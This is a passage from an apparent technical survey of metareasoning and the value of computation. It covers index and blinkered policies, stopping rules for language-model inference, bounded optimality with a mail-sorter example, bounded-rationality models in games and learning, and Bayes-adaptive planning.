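Playing a bandit arm can be worthwhile for its own reward, but a simulation is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent finally does. A common substitute for estimating the value of a computation is to compute whatever reduces uncertainty the most. This ignores whether the result could change the decision, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that it can be arbitrarily wasteful. Suppose an agent has to guess a fair coin flip, with a loss of 0.01 if it is wrong, and also whether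 an event with a probability of 10 per cent will occur, with a loss of 1 if it is wrong. Finding out the coin flip provides 1 bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005. Finding out about the event provides only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, twenty times as much. However, a computation that provides very little information can't have a high myopic value if the possible losses are limited.

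The other substitute is the score used in UCT, a tree search method that treats each position as a bandit problem. Tuisov derives this score from the myopic value of computation in two steps. The first replaces a simulation's effect on the final move with its effect on the choice at each position along the way. The second replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each option's value. The score takes little computation, but it doesn't account for how far apart the available moves are in value or whether a discovery deep in the tree could change the final choice.

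### Why no index is optimal

Hay and colleagues show with a small example that scoring each option's next computation without reference to the other options cannot always give the right choice. This rules out an equivalent of the Gittins index, which scores each arm of a bandit separately, even though computations resemble plays of an arm.

The agent has three options. The risky option yields −1.5 or 1.5 and the steady option yields 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability. The third option has a known payoff. The agent can find out exactly what the risky or the steady option yields by giving up 0.2 for each.

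Let the known payoff be 0. If the agent stops at once, it takes the steady option, worth 1 on average. If it looks at the risky option first, it takes that option when it pays 1.5 and otherwise takes the steady option without looking at it. This is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot1.5+\tfrac12\cdot1-0.2=1.05.$$

If the agent looks at the steady option first and finds 1.75, it takes that option. If it finds 0.25, it should also look at the risky option, which leaves it with 0.675 on average after subtracting another 0.2 for the second look. Looking at the steady option first is therefore worth $\tfrac12\cdot1.75+\tfrac12\cdot0.675-0.2=1.0125$.

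Changing the known payoff to 1 reverses the order. The table shows how much the agent gains by continuing optimally instead of stopping immediately.

| Known payoff | Look at the risky option first | Look at the steady option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

When the known option yields nothing, the agent can fall back on the steady option without investigating it. When the known option yields 1, it is as good a fallback as the steady option, so the agent loses nothing by investigating the steady option first. The risky and steady options are the same in both cases, so scores calculated from each of them alone could not reverse the order of investigation.

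The same difficulty arises in Pandora's box with optional inspection. If the agent had to look at an option before taking it, the Gittins indices would be 1.1 for the risky option and 1.35 for the steady one, and looking at the steady option first would be right in both cases.

The known payoff has a simpler effect on whether to compute at all. Hay and colleagues proved that, in any state, the known payoffs for which the agent should keep computing form a single interval. In the example, the agent should look at something whenever the known payoff is below 1.35.

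### The blinkered policy

Without an index, the agent needs an approximation that looks further ahead than the myopic rule. Hay and colleagues proposed the *blinkered policy*, which accounts for any number of future computations, but only about one option at a time. For each option, it calculates how much the agent could gain by investigating that option alone, assuming the value of the best other option stays at its current estimate. The agent then runs the next computation for the option with the highest gain, and repeats the assessment after seeing the result.

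This approach applies when each computation provides information about only one option. A problem with 25 coins splits into 25 problems, each with one coin and a sure payment, which a computer can solve exactly. Coins with the same prior can share one set of solutions. Hay and colleagues solved the problem for 129 different sure payments and interpolated between them. At a cost of 0.001 per flip, this requires about four million table entries, regardless of the number of coins.

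The blinkered value of a computation is at least its myopic value and at most its true value. Unlike an index, it depends on the best alternative, so the ranking of two options can change when a third improves.

In simulated problems with 25 coins, the blinkered policy lost significantly less than every other method tested, where losses included both poor final choices and a penalty for computation. The myopic rule soon stopped improving as this penalty shrank, because it quickly reached states in which no single flip could change its choice. A standard bandit rule did worse than the blinkered policy even after Hay and colleagues gave it a good stopping rule.

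A Go program has no prior over the value of its moves, so the policy does not apply directly. Hay and colleagues instead derived an upper limit on what further simulations could be worth. Let $\bar x_\alpha$ be the average result of the move that currently looks best, and $\bar x_i$ the average of another move after $n_i$ simulations, with all results between 0 and 1. The value of simulating move $i$ further is at most

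$$\frac{2(1-\bar x_\alpha)}{n_i}\exp\!\big(-1.37\,(\bar x_\alpha-\bar x_i)^2\,n_i\big)$$

per simulation. The exponential term limits the probability that the move will overtake the leader, and the rest limits how much the agent would gain if it did. If the leader averages 0.6 and another move 0.5, this limit is about 0.03 after 20 simulations and falls below one in a million after about 530.

Hay and colleagues used these limits to choose which moves the Go program Pachi simulated from the current position, and kept UCT for the positions further down the tree. The program made its move once no simulation could be worth more than $10^{-6}$, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. This version played 1,000 games at each setting against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine on a 9×9 board. Its best result was winning 64 per cent at 10,000 simulations per move.

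The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher budgets. Stopping early led to poor moves when there were few simulations, and the saved simulations helped little later when there were many. The experiment also doesn't fully match the theory, because Pachi reuses simulations from earlier moves. A simulation can therefore help with several decisions, but the formula includes only its benefit to the current one. When Hay and colleagues turned off this reuse for both programs, their version won even more often.

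### The cost of choosing computations

Every rule of this kind takes time to apply, and the ideal rule takes too much time. Tuisov notes that finding the exact value of computation is generally as hard as solving the original search problem. If an agent tried to decide how much effort to put into choosing its computations, that decision would also take computation, and so on without end.

A designer can cut this regress short by doing most of the computation in advance. In *Learning to select computations* (2018), Callaway, Gul and colleagues trained an agent to estimate the value of computation from quantities that are easier to calculate. They used the fact that the benefit of computing must lie between the myopic benefit of one computation and the value of perfect information. After one simulated heads in the coin example, these limits are 0 and 0.042. Even a small weight on the upper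 limit makes the agent continue where the myopic rule stops.

Their estimate has the form

$$w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1+w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}+w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}-w_4\,c.$$

$\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the myopic benefit before costs, and $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the value of perfect information. $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the value of perfect information about only the unknowns the computation concerns, such as one coin's bias. The first three weights add up to 1, and $w_4$ is at least 1 because one computation may lead to others. This leaves three numbers to learn, which training sets by trying different weights on many simulated problems.

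Callaway and colleagues tested the method on problems with two to five coins and a limit of 24 simulated flips. The table shows the average payoff minus the penalty for computation.

| Method | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 |
| General-purpose deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 |
| Always computing up to the limit | 0.20 |

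The learned weights do no better than the blinkered policy here, but they also apply when one computation affects several options. In planning problems where several routes share a step, discovering the reward at that step changes the value of every one of those routes. The learned weights scored 0.392 per step on such problems, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic rule.

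Callaway and colleagues tested whether choosing computations carefully is worth the time it takes by simulating an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. A supercomputer can simulate the damage to one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy took about 1 millisecond to choose the next city when there were 10 cities and 3 milliseconds when there were 30. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, a deliberately pessimistic assumption, the manager would lose at most one simulation over the day. The policy made better evacuation decisions than one that spread the simulations evenly.

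This comparison leaves out the training time, which is reasonable if the agent will face many similar decisions. The method also benefits from the simulations being slow. If a simulation took 3 milliseconds, choosing it this carefully would halve the number the agent could run. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The designer also needs an accurate model of what each computation is likely to reveal, and an agent that is still learning about its environment may not have one.

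### Index rules for language models

The index fails in the general metalevel problem because the agent can take an option without examining it. A language model, however, cannot submit an answer it has not generated, so some decisions about how much it should compute look much more like the original Pandora's box problem.

A common way to improve a model's answers is *best-of-N*, in which the model generates a fixed number of answers to the same question and a scoring model picks the best. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as a box, and opening a box subtracts something from the agent's final score. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each answer subtracted 0.02, every box would have an index of 0.8, so the agent should generate answers until one scores above 0.8. This takes five answers on average.

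In practice, the agent doesn't know how the scores for a new question are distributed. Each answer therefore gives it information about the boxes still closed, so the boxes are no longer independent. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm learns the stopping threshold as it goes, and they proved that it performs nearly as well as the optimal rule for a known distribution. In experiments on two datasets, it matched best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers.

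An index rule also applies when many questions share a budget and a *verifier*, such as a set of unit tests for code, can confirm a correct answer. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, points out that each failed attempt at a question lowers the estimated chance of solving it, so a question can only become less promising until it is solved. If attempts are independent and use the same amount of compute, the best policy is to try the question with the highest current chance of success.

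But this optimal rule may do no better than cycling through the unsolved questions. With a uniform prior on each question's success rate, the next attempt at a question after $f$ failures succeeds with probability $1/(f+2)$, so the agent always tries the unsolved question with the fewest failures. To do better, it needs information that distinguishes the questions.

Bae tested this on stored attempts at mathematics, programming and formal-proof problems. On the hardest set, using a related model's past results on the same questions raised the share solved from 14 to 27 per cent. Three standard policies performed similarly when given this information. The gain disappeared when the ranking of questions implied by the past results was only weakly correlated with true difficulty, and nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers.

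Without a verifier to end the attempts early, the agent has to divide its budget among the questions beforehand. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, adding one more to $k$ planned attempts raises the chance of at least one success by $p(1-p)^k$. The tenth attempt adds 3.9 percentage points for a question with $p=0.1$, but only 0.9 for $p=0.01$ and 0.1 for $p=0.5$. An extra attempt therefore helps most on questions of intermediate difficulty. Bae found at least 13 published methods that give the hardest questions the most attempts. This approach works well when the model can solve most of the questions. On hard sets, even the best rule of this kind achieved at most 13 per cent of the possible improvement over an equal division.

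Another use of the index is to decide how long a model should reason about one question. Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, trained a small add-on that reads a partial chain of reasoning and predicts the probability $\psi(t)$ of a correct answer after $t$ more tokens. If each token costs $\lambda$, they treat the next $t$ tokens as a box with opening cost $\lambda t$, whose index is

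$$1-\frac{\lambda t}{\psi(t)}.$$

The agent chooses the $t$ that maximizes this index. Suppose every 1,000 tokens carry a penalty of 0.1, and the predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.2 after 1,000 tokens and 0.6 after 2,000. The index is 0.5 for 1,000 tokens and 0.67 for 2,000, so the agent should continue unless its current best answer is at least 67 per cent likely to be correct. If it considered only the next 1,000 tokens, it would stop at 50 per cent.

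With a 4-billion-parameter model, this rule matched the accuracy of fixed cut-offs on four sets of mathematics problems while using 26 per cent less computation. The add-on was sometimes overconfident, which made the model reason for too long.

The index theorem does not fully cover this method. Several attempts at one question are not independent, since a failure suggests that the question is hard. One version also lets the agent choose which of several models will continue a chain of reasoning, so it can play the same arm in more than one way. Without a verifier, the agent can only estimate how good its current best answer is. The experiments support the rule as a heuristic, and its success depends as much on the predictions as on the index.

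When an agent chooses a model configuration by testing candidates on benchmark questions, it can again take an option that it has not fully examined. The optimality proof of Xie and colleagues does not cover this case. It also assumes that configurations are independent, but in one of their benchmarks 1,500 configurations combine 15 models with 100 prompt templates, so testing one helps predict the scores of many others. Their practical method still uses the index to decide what to test and when to stop. It then chooses the configuration whose estimated score minus one standard deviation is highest, which penalises configurations with little testing. The stopping rule typically ended testing at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of testing everything.

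### When more thinking makes an answer worse

In the metalevel model, a computation can waste resources, but it never lowers the expected quality of the final choice if the agent's beliefs correctly describe what the computation is likely to show. This is because the agent can always ignore the result and act as it would have before.

Reasoning in a language model can violate this assumption. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that longer chains of reasoning are often uncorrelated with correctness and can reduce accuracy. Everything the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next, so it can't easily discard a bad line of reasoning. Generating another thousand tokens therefore risks losing a correct answer, in addition to using time and money. Saving earlier answers helps only if the agent can tell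 which was best.

*MetaCtrl* (2026) describes this kind of overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, and adds a controller that can continue, redirect or end the reasoning. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) makes choosing what to work on next an explicit part of a language-model agent. On four benchmarks with three leading models, this agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also kept improving at budgets where direct control often levelled off.

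The regress problem returns with these agents because deciding what to compute can take more computation. The tornado policy needed a few milliseconds to choose a simulation that ran for at least 15 minutes. If an agent uses a language model to decide what a language model should do next, the decision can take as much computation as the work it controls.

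## Choosing the best program for a given machine

Deciding how much to compute takes computation too, which leads to a regress. Das (2006) notes in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that most research stops after the first step and treats the result as good enough.

Russell and Subramanian avoid it with bounded optimality, a standard for judging whole programs instead of single decisions. A designer writes the program, and the agent's computations and actions all follow from it.

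### Judging programs instead of decisions

Let $M$ be the machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a class of environments in which environment $E$ has probability $p(E)$. When $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$, some history of events results, and $V(l,M,E)$ is the utility of that history. A program is *bounded optimal* if it achieves the maximum in

$$\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}\ \sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}}p(E)\,V(l,M,E).$$

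The cost of thinking needs no separate term. The environment carries on while the program computes, so $V$ already includes whatever the delay does.

Perfect rationality maximises the same sum over every possible rule for turning observations into actions, including rules whose actions no program on $M$ could produce in time. A perfectly rational chess player would never lose on time, whereas a program that searched every line of play to the end would lose every tournament game that way.

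Optimal metalevel control finds the best sequence of computations for one decision, assuming that choosing the sequence takes no computing time. Under bounded optimality, the controller that chooses the computations is part of the program and runs on the same machine. A chess program with an elaborate controller must therefore be compared with programs that spend that time searching. If a program that always searches for 30 seconds wins more games, it is the better program, and its designer doesn't have to show that 30 seconds was the right search time for any particular move.

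### A mail sorter with a deadline

Russell and Subramanian worked out the bounded-optimal program for a simplified mail sorter. The machine photographs the address on each letter, reads the postcode and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading a postcode, such as neural networks of different sizes. Each procedure has a running time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, its expected score. A program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. When time runs out, the sorter acts on the result of the highest-quality procedure it has finished. If it has finished none, it rejects the letter.

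Suppose a correctly sorted letter scores 1 and any other letter scores 0. A fast network takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, and a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time.

If the deadline is known, the sorter needs only one procedure, the best one that finishes in time. That is the fast network for a deadline of 3 seconds and the slow one for a deadline of 6. One procedure is also enough if there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$. The best procedure is then the one with the highest $q_i-ct_i$. When $c$ is 0.05 per second, the slow network scores 0.70 and the fast one 0.55. When $c$ is 0.15, the fast network is better, with 0.45 to the slow one's 0.30.

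Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain. In the mail sorter, the deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which a signal announces just in time for the machine to act. If $D$ is the deadline and $S_i$ is the time at which the $i$th procedure in the sequence finishes, a sequence in order of increasing quality has an expected score of

$$\sum_i q_i\,\Pr(S_i\le D<S_{i+1}),$$

where the last procedure's result stays available however late the deadline comes. Let $D$ be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds.

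| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Fast network only | 0.54 |
| Slow network only | 0.54 |
| Slow network, then fast | 0.54 |
| Fast network, then slow | 0.69 |

Running the fast network first delays the slow one by a second, but it gives the sorter something to act on if the next letter comes early. Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, with each taking at least as long as the one before.

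With 40 networks, this still leaves about a trillion possible sequences. Their algorithm builds the best sequence step by step, using a number of operations proportional to $n^2L$, where $n$ is the number of procedures and $L$ is their total running time. If the 40 networks take 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 40 seconds to run, $n^2L$ is about 1.3 million. When the deadline follows an exponential distribution, or a uniform one over a long enough interval, the number of operations grows only as $n^2$.

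In a simulation with 40 networks, the best sequence outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent at the most productive speed, around six letters a minute. The gain required no extra hardware. It was larger when arrival times varied more, because choosing a single network means relying on one estimate of the time available.

The proof covers only programs that run a fixed list of given procedures. A program outside that set, such as one that looks at the handwriting before choosing a network, might do better on the same chip. The theorem also requires knowing every procedure's quality and running time, as well as the distribution of deadlines.

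### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is sensitive to small details. A slightly faster chip might change which sequence is best, just as rewriting one instruction can make a sorting algorithm slightly faster. Computer scientists usually ignore such differences and compare growth rates. Russell and Subramanian defined *asymptotic bounded optimality* to ignore them too.

Let $n$ measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be program $l$'s worst result over environments of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are fixed numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that

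$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n)$$

for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$, where $kM$ is the same machine running $k$ times as fast. In other words, the program would match any rival if its machine were faster by a constant factor. The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs decide for themselves how long to run.

When the task is to produce a correct answer as quickly as possible, the programs that meet this definition are exactly the ones with the best growth rate in the usual theory of algorithms. The definition also has that theory's weakness, because it doesn't limit $k$. A program that needed a machine a million times faster would still qualify. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property is of little use if $k$ is enormous.

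The slack makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of deadline. Such a *universal program* runs the best program for a short deadline, then the best one for a deadline twice as long, and so on. The same doubling schedule makes contract algorithms interruptible. For deadlines of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 seconds, the mail sorter would run nothing, then the fast network twice, and then the slow network. The slow network would finish after 6 seconds on the original machine. On a machine four times as fast, the fast network would first finish after 0.25 seconds and the slow one after 1.5. No program on the original machine can match the fast network's results before 1 second or the slow network's before 4 seconds, so the universal program on the faster machine is at least as good as any program on the original one, whenever the deadline comes.

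The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If delay instead carries a known penalty, the designer must supply a target quality, and the program stops once it reaches that target. The right target is the quality at which the best program for that penalty would act, which is 0.9 for the mail sorter at a penalty of 0.05 per second and 0.6 at 0.15. The designer must therefore already know a good deal about the solution to set the target. Russell and Subramanian leave out deadlines that arrive without warning.

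### Who finds the program

A bounded-optimal program always exists when the set of programs is finite, but finding it may be much harder than running it. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them would score best at tournament chess against human grandmasters, but nobody could find it by trying every program.

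Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that a general theory could identify the best program for a given machine. A game could require a player to factor a large integer, so a theory that described the best program for every game would have to describe the best program for factoring. Complexity theorists find it extremely difficult to prove what the best program for a specific task can achieve. Orton concludes that a theory must either stay at a high level or cover only one aspect of limited computation.

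Das agrees that bounded optimality moves the problem of being rational to the designer without removing it. But the designer has to solve it only once, whereas an agent that optimised its own deliberation would have to solve it at every decision. At six letters a minute, a mail sorter handles about three million letters a year, so even a long search for a better sequence is soon worthwhile.

Das suggests that evolution may have done this search for people, giving them a near-optimal program for the environments they inhabit. This could explain some apparent irrationality, because a brain has to handle conversation, navigation and money with the same resources. A crude method for one task may belong to the best overall program if it leaves more capacity for the others. This is a hypothesis about people, and it helps with building an artificial agent only if the designer can run a comparable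 search.

An offline search also needs an assumed class of environments, and the result can be poor if that class is wrong. The fast-then-slow sequence is the best program for deadlines spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds. If letters instead arrive every 4.5 seconds, the slow network never finishes when it runs after the fast one, so the sequence scores 0.60, while the slow network alone would score 0.90.

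Das proposes testing programs on problems as close as possible to those they will be used on. When nobody can prove a program optimal, Das would settle for the best known one, meaning the one people would choose if they had to hand over their own decisions in that domain. Bounded optimality is then a way to compare known programs, which is useful to an engineer but much weaker than the guarantee for the mail sorter.

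### When the program has to learn

The formal definition covers learning agents. A program can store what it has observed and change its behaviour, and $V$ includes both the reward it gives up while exploring and the consequences of thinking slowly. For a coin with a uniform prior, the best program for a given machine would optimally balance learning and computing. But this requires probabilities for every environment the agent might face. A learner in an unknown world doesn't have well-founded ones, and the ideal agent AIXI, which assigns probabilities to all computable environments, cannot be computed.

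Russell and Subramanian proved a result about learning, but in their model the learning happens outside the agent. A separate algorithm studies training examples and produces one reading procedure for each possible running time, along with an estimate of its quality. Suppose each procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with its running time, and each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. The sequence built from them then scores at most

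$$\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$$

less than the bounded-optimal program. The second error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\epsilon_q=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.04. For some classes of procedure, the number of examples needed to make such errors unlikely grows only polynomially.

The sorter isn't penalized for mistakes in training, and the letters it sees later come from the same distribution as the training letters. Misrouting one letter doesn't affect the next, because the environment resets after every action. Russell and Subramanian list these as restrictions to remove. They add that an agent that learns for itself may have no stable best configuration if its program is too small. It would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

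Das stresses that such an agent has no offline model to practise on, so its early failures count against it. The difficulty arises even in a simple prediction task, where an agent sees 100 examples one after another, guesses whether each belongs to a certain class, and then learns the answer. Full Bayesian updating would usually take too much computation. The agent could instead use any of several standard learning algorithms, but none is clearly best across domains.

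### Games between limited players

Limits on a machine can change which behaviour is best, as a well-known result about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In each round, two players receive 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 4 and the other receives 0. If both players know the number of rounds and can reason without limit, they defect every time. Defecting is best in the last round, so cooperating in the round before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

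Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can return when the players are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A player needs memory to count the rounds and defect at the end, so each player can prevent this by requiring the other to follow a pattern that uses up its memory and punishing any departure. Orton reports a later version of the theorem, in which a game of 1,000 rounds has an equilibrium where both players' average payoff is at least 2.9 per round if at least one player has fewer than about 36,000 states.

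In Orton's own model of games, each player can prepare for a chess match by memorising strong moves from a slow but powerful engine, at a small penalty $\lambda$ for each position. During the match, the player uses the memorised moves where they apply and an ordinary, faster method elsewhere. A short list is enough against a predictable opponent, because the player can follow the memorised moves until the position is clearly winning and then play on unaided. The list must be much longer if the opponent varies its moves.

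The main theorem measures how much variation is needed. Suppose that in equilibrium the first player's expected score is $v$, and that the engine, playing for the first player, would always beat the second. Consider the positions in which the first player, following the engine, first reaches an expected score of at least $v'$. If $L$ is the maximum length of a game, the entropy $H$ of these positions, which measures how widely they are spread, satisfies

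$$H\ \ge\ (v'-v-0.01)\left(\ln\frac{1}{\lambda L}-5\right)$$

for any $v'$ between $v+0.01$ and 1. With $v=0.5$, $v'=0.9$, $L=100$ and a penalty of $10^{-10}$ per position, the spread must be at least as wide as about 190 equally likely positions. A player with unlimited computation could play chess perfectly without any randomness.

Orton tested the idea on the chess program Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move for preparation and 10 during play. Preparation was very effective against a predictable version of the program and less so as its moves became more random. With enough randomness, the opponent lost more from weak moves than it gained from being hard to predict. Orton's algorithms for finding the best preparation against a fixed opponent and for finding an approximate equilibrium both run in polynomial time, though Orton concedes that the equilibrium algorithm's guaranteed running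 time is too long to be practical.

### Buying lower regret with computation

A second model, which Orton developed with Damon Falck, links computation directly to learning. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent faces a new problem, runs $B$ of its $N$ algorithms on it, and keeps the best answer. Each algorithm's loss in a round lies between 0 and 1, and an adversary may set the losses in any pattern. The agent's regret is its total loss minus that of the single best algorithm over all the rounds.

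An agent whose choices are predictable can do very badly. The adversary can make every algorithm it runs fail while the others succeed, which leads to a regret of at least $(1-B/N)T$. Orton and Falck's method avoids this by adding random noise to each algorithm's past total and running the $B$ algorithms with the lowest results. The agent falls further behind only when the algorithm that takes the lead is not among the $B$ it ran, and the noise makes this unlikely. They proved that the expected regret is at most

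$$2\,T^{1/(B+1)}\,(1+\ln N)^{B/(B+1)}.$$

With ten algorithms and 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 363 when the agent runs one algorithm per round, 96 when it runs two and 49 when it runs three. More computation per round therefore makes up for not knowing which algorithm is best. Orton notes that Bhaskara and colleagues later obtained a better bound, which stops growing with the number of rounds once $B$ reaches 2.

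Both bounds assume that the agent finds out afterwards how every algorithm would have done, which normally requires running them all. For an agent that sees only the results of the algorithms it ran, Orton and Falck proved a bound that shrinks with $B$ in the same way but is larger, because the agent has to estimate the results it didn't see. The comparison also favors the agent, which can run several algorithms per round while the benchmark runs only one.

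### A framework for lifelong learning

Orton's third model is a lifelong reinforcement learner. It collects *experts*, which are learned policies that also predict how well they will do in the next round. The agent follows the expert with the lowest predicted loss, and drops any expert whose actual losses exceed its predictions by more than a set allowance $\gamma(m)$ after $m$ uses. After $R$ rounds with $K$ experts, the agent's total loss is at most the sum of the lowest predictions made in each round by experts in good standing, plus

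$$K\left(\gamma\!\left(\frac{R}{K}\right)+1\right).$$

With $\gamma(m)=\sqrt m$, the extra loss per round is at most 0.11 for 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, and about 0.01 for 10,000 experts and 100 million rounds. The agent can therefore keep adding experts forever if it adds them slowly enough.

New experts come from a search through short programs that can use a growing store of knowledge. For instance, once the store contains a routine for applying a function to every item in a list, a program that uses it becomes short enough to find. A short program can also call a better problem-solving method if the store contains one. Orton proved that the search then finds good solutions almost as often as that method does, as long as those solutions are clearly better than the alternatives.

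In its basic form, the search takes constant time per problem, but the constant is enormous. Trying every program and every new piece of knowledge of up to 50 bits each requires testing about $10^{30}$ combinations. Orton therefore lets a practitioner supply other methods, such as neural networks, to propose candidates. The framework then guarantees good performance only if those methods propose good candidates.

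The model also limits the reward in each round to between 0 and 1 and treats maximising it as a separate problem in every round. Orton gives the example of an expert that always steers into a volcano. The agent may follow this expert until the expert's predictions have failed often enough, which is acceptable in a simulated game but not for a robot that can be destroyed. The guarantee would not account for the damage, because it compares the agent only with predictions made in the situations the agent has reached. Once the robot was destroyed, every accurate expert would predict no reward, so the agent would meet the guarantee while earning nothing.

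## Planning over beliefs in an unknown environment

An agent in an unknown Markov decision process (MDP) has to learn where its actions lead as well as what rewards they bring. In principle, it can solve this problem exactly by adding what it has learned to the state, as it did with the coin's counts of heads and tails, and then planning. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (1996) credits this solution to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. The solution's drawback is the amount of computation it needs.

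### Adding the belief to the state

Duff and Barto's example has two places and two actions. Each action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to the other place, with a probability that the agent doesn't know. There are four such probabilities, one for each action in each place. The agent can learn each one by counting how often it stayed and how often it moved, which makes eight counts in all. Its current place and these counts together form one state of a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*.

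If the agent is in place $s$ with belief $b$, the most it can expect to earn from then on is

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s',b')\Big\}.$$

Here $r(s,a,b)$ is the reward the agent expects from action $a$, and $b'$ is its belief after seeing that the action led to $s'$. The probabilities come from the counts, as in the coin example.

The only difference from an ordinary planning problem is that the belief on the right-hand side has changed, which is enough to account for exploration. If the agent learns something useful from an action, $V(s',b')$ is higher on average, so the action's value includes the benefit of the better choices it makes possible. No policy can do better than the one this equation defines, on average over the agent's prior.

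Each step in the two-place example can continue in four ways, so there are $4^{20}$ possible histories of 20 steps, or about $10^{12}$. Many of these histories produce the same counts, which leaves fewer than 900,000 belief states at the twentieth step. With ten places and two actions, there are $20^{20}$ histories, or about $10^{26}$, and 200 counts. Most of those counts are still zero after 20 steps, so merging histories helps much less.

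The agent has to plan under partial observation, because the transition probabilities are hidden. Such planning is PSPACE-hard in general. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) reports that there is no efficient way even to guarantee a good approximation, citing Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) and Lusena and colleagues (2001). Bandit problems are an exception because the Gittins index solves them, but that solution no longer works when the agent has to move between states.

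### A room full of levers

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.5 per step by staying where it is, for a discounted total of 5.0. A room with levers is three steps away, and the agent gets no reward on the way there. Each pull of a lever gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent has a uniform prior over each lever's unknown success rate. Each lever is therefore equivalent to the coin, with a Gittins index of 0.703.

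If there is only one lever, the agent should stay where it is. Even in the best case for the trip, where the agent learns the lever's success rate on arrival and can still collect 0.5 per step in the room if the lever turns out to be worse, it would average 0.625 per step. That is worth 6.25 on arrival, but only $0.729\times6.25=4.56$ three steps earlier.

With an unlimited supply of levers, the agent should go. It can pull one lever until its index drops below 0.703, then switch to a fresh one and repeat. By the definition of the index, this earns 0.703 per unit of discounted time, which is worth 7.03 on arrival and $0.729\times7.03=5.12$ at the start.

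The levers and their indices are the same in both cases, but the right decision depends on how many other levers the agent can reach from the room, which no single lever's index can reflect. In a bandit problem, the agent can choose any arm in any round, whereas here it must walk away from the sure payment to reach the levers. The first step provides no payment or information, so all of its value comes from later choices.

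To compute one score for the whole room, a planner would have to solve the planning problem inside it. If the room has doors to other rooms, that problem includes the planning problems in those rooms, so the planner would still have to solve the full Bayes-adaptive MDP.

### Planning without planning to learn

The simplest approximation is *certainty equivalence*. The agent treats its current estimates as the truth, solves the resulting ordinary MDP, takes one step and updates its estimates. This agent expects 0.5 from every lever, so it values the trip at 3.65 and never goes, however many levers there are. Duff and Barto quote a 1965 MIT report's warning that if a good policy looks bad at first, the agent may never collect the evidence that it is good.

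A common remedy is an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. The planner still solves the MDP built from the current estimates, but with the bonuses added. If each untried lever carries a bonus of $x$ per pull and staying put carries none, the trip looks worthwhile when

$$0.729\cdot\frac{0.5+x}{1-0.9}>5,$$

or when $x$ is above about 0.186. This condition is the same for one lever as for an unlimited supply, because the plan treats the bonus as if it would last for ever. Any bonus large enough to send the agent to the full room also sends it on the wasted trip to the single lever.

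Duff and Barto tried to apply the Gittins index to this problem. Each action available in the agent's current state starts an excursion that ends when the agent returns to that state, and they treated each excursion as an arm. The agent first uses certainty equivalence to fix how it would behave during the excursions. It then computes a Gittins index for each action, based on its uncertainty about where that action leads, and takes the action with the highest index. After every step, it updates its beliefs and builds a new set of arms for its new state.

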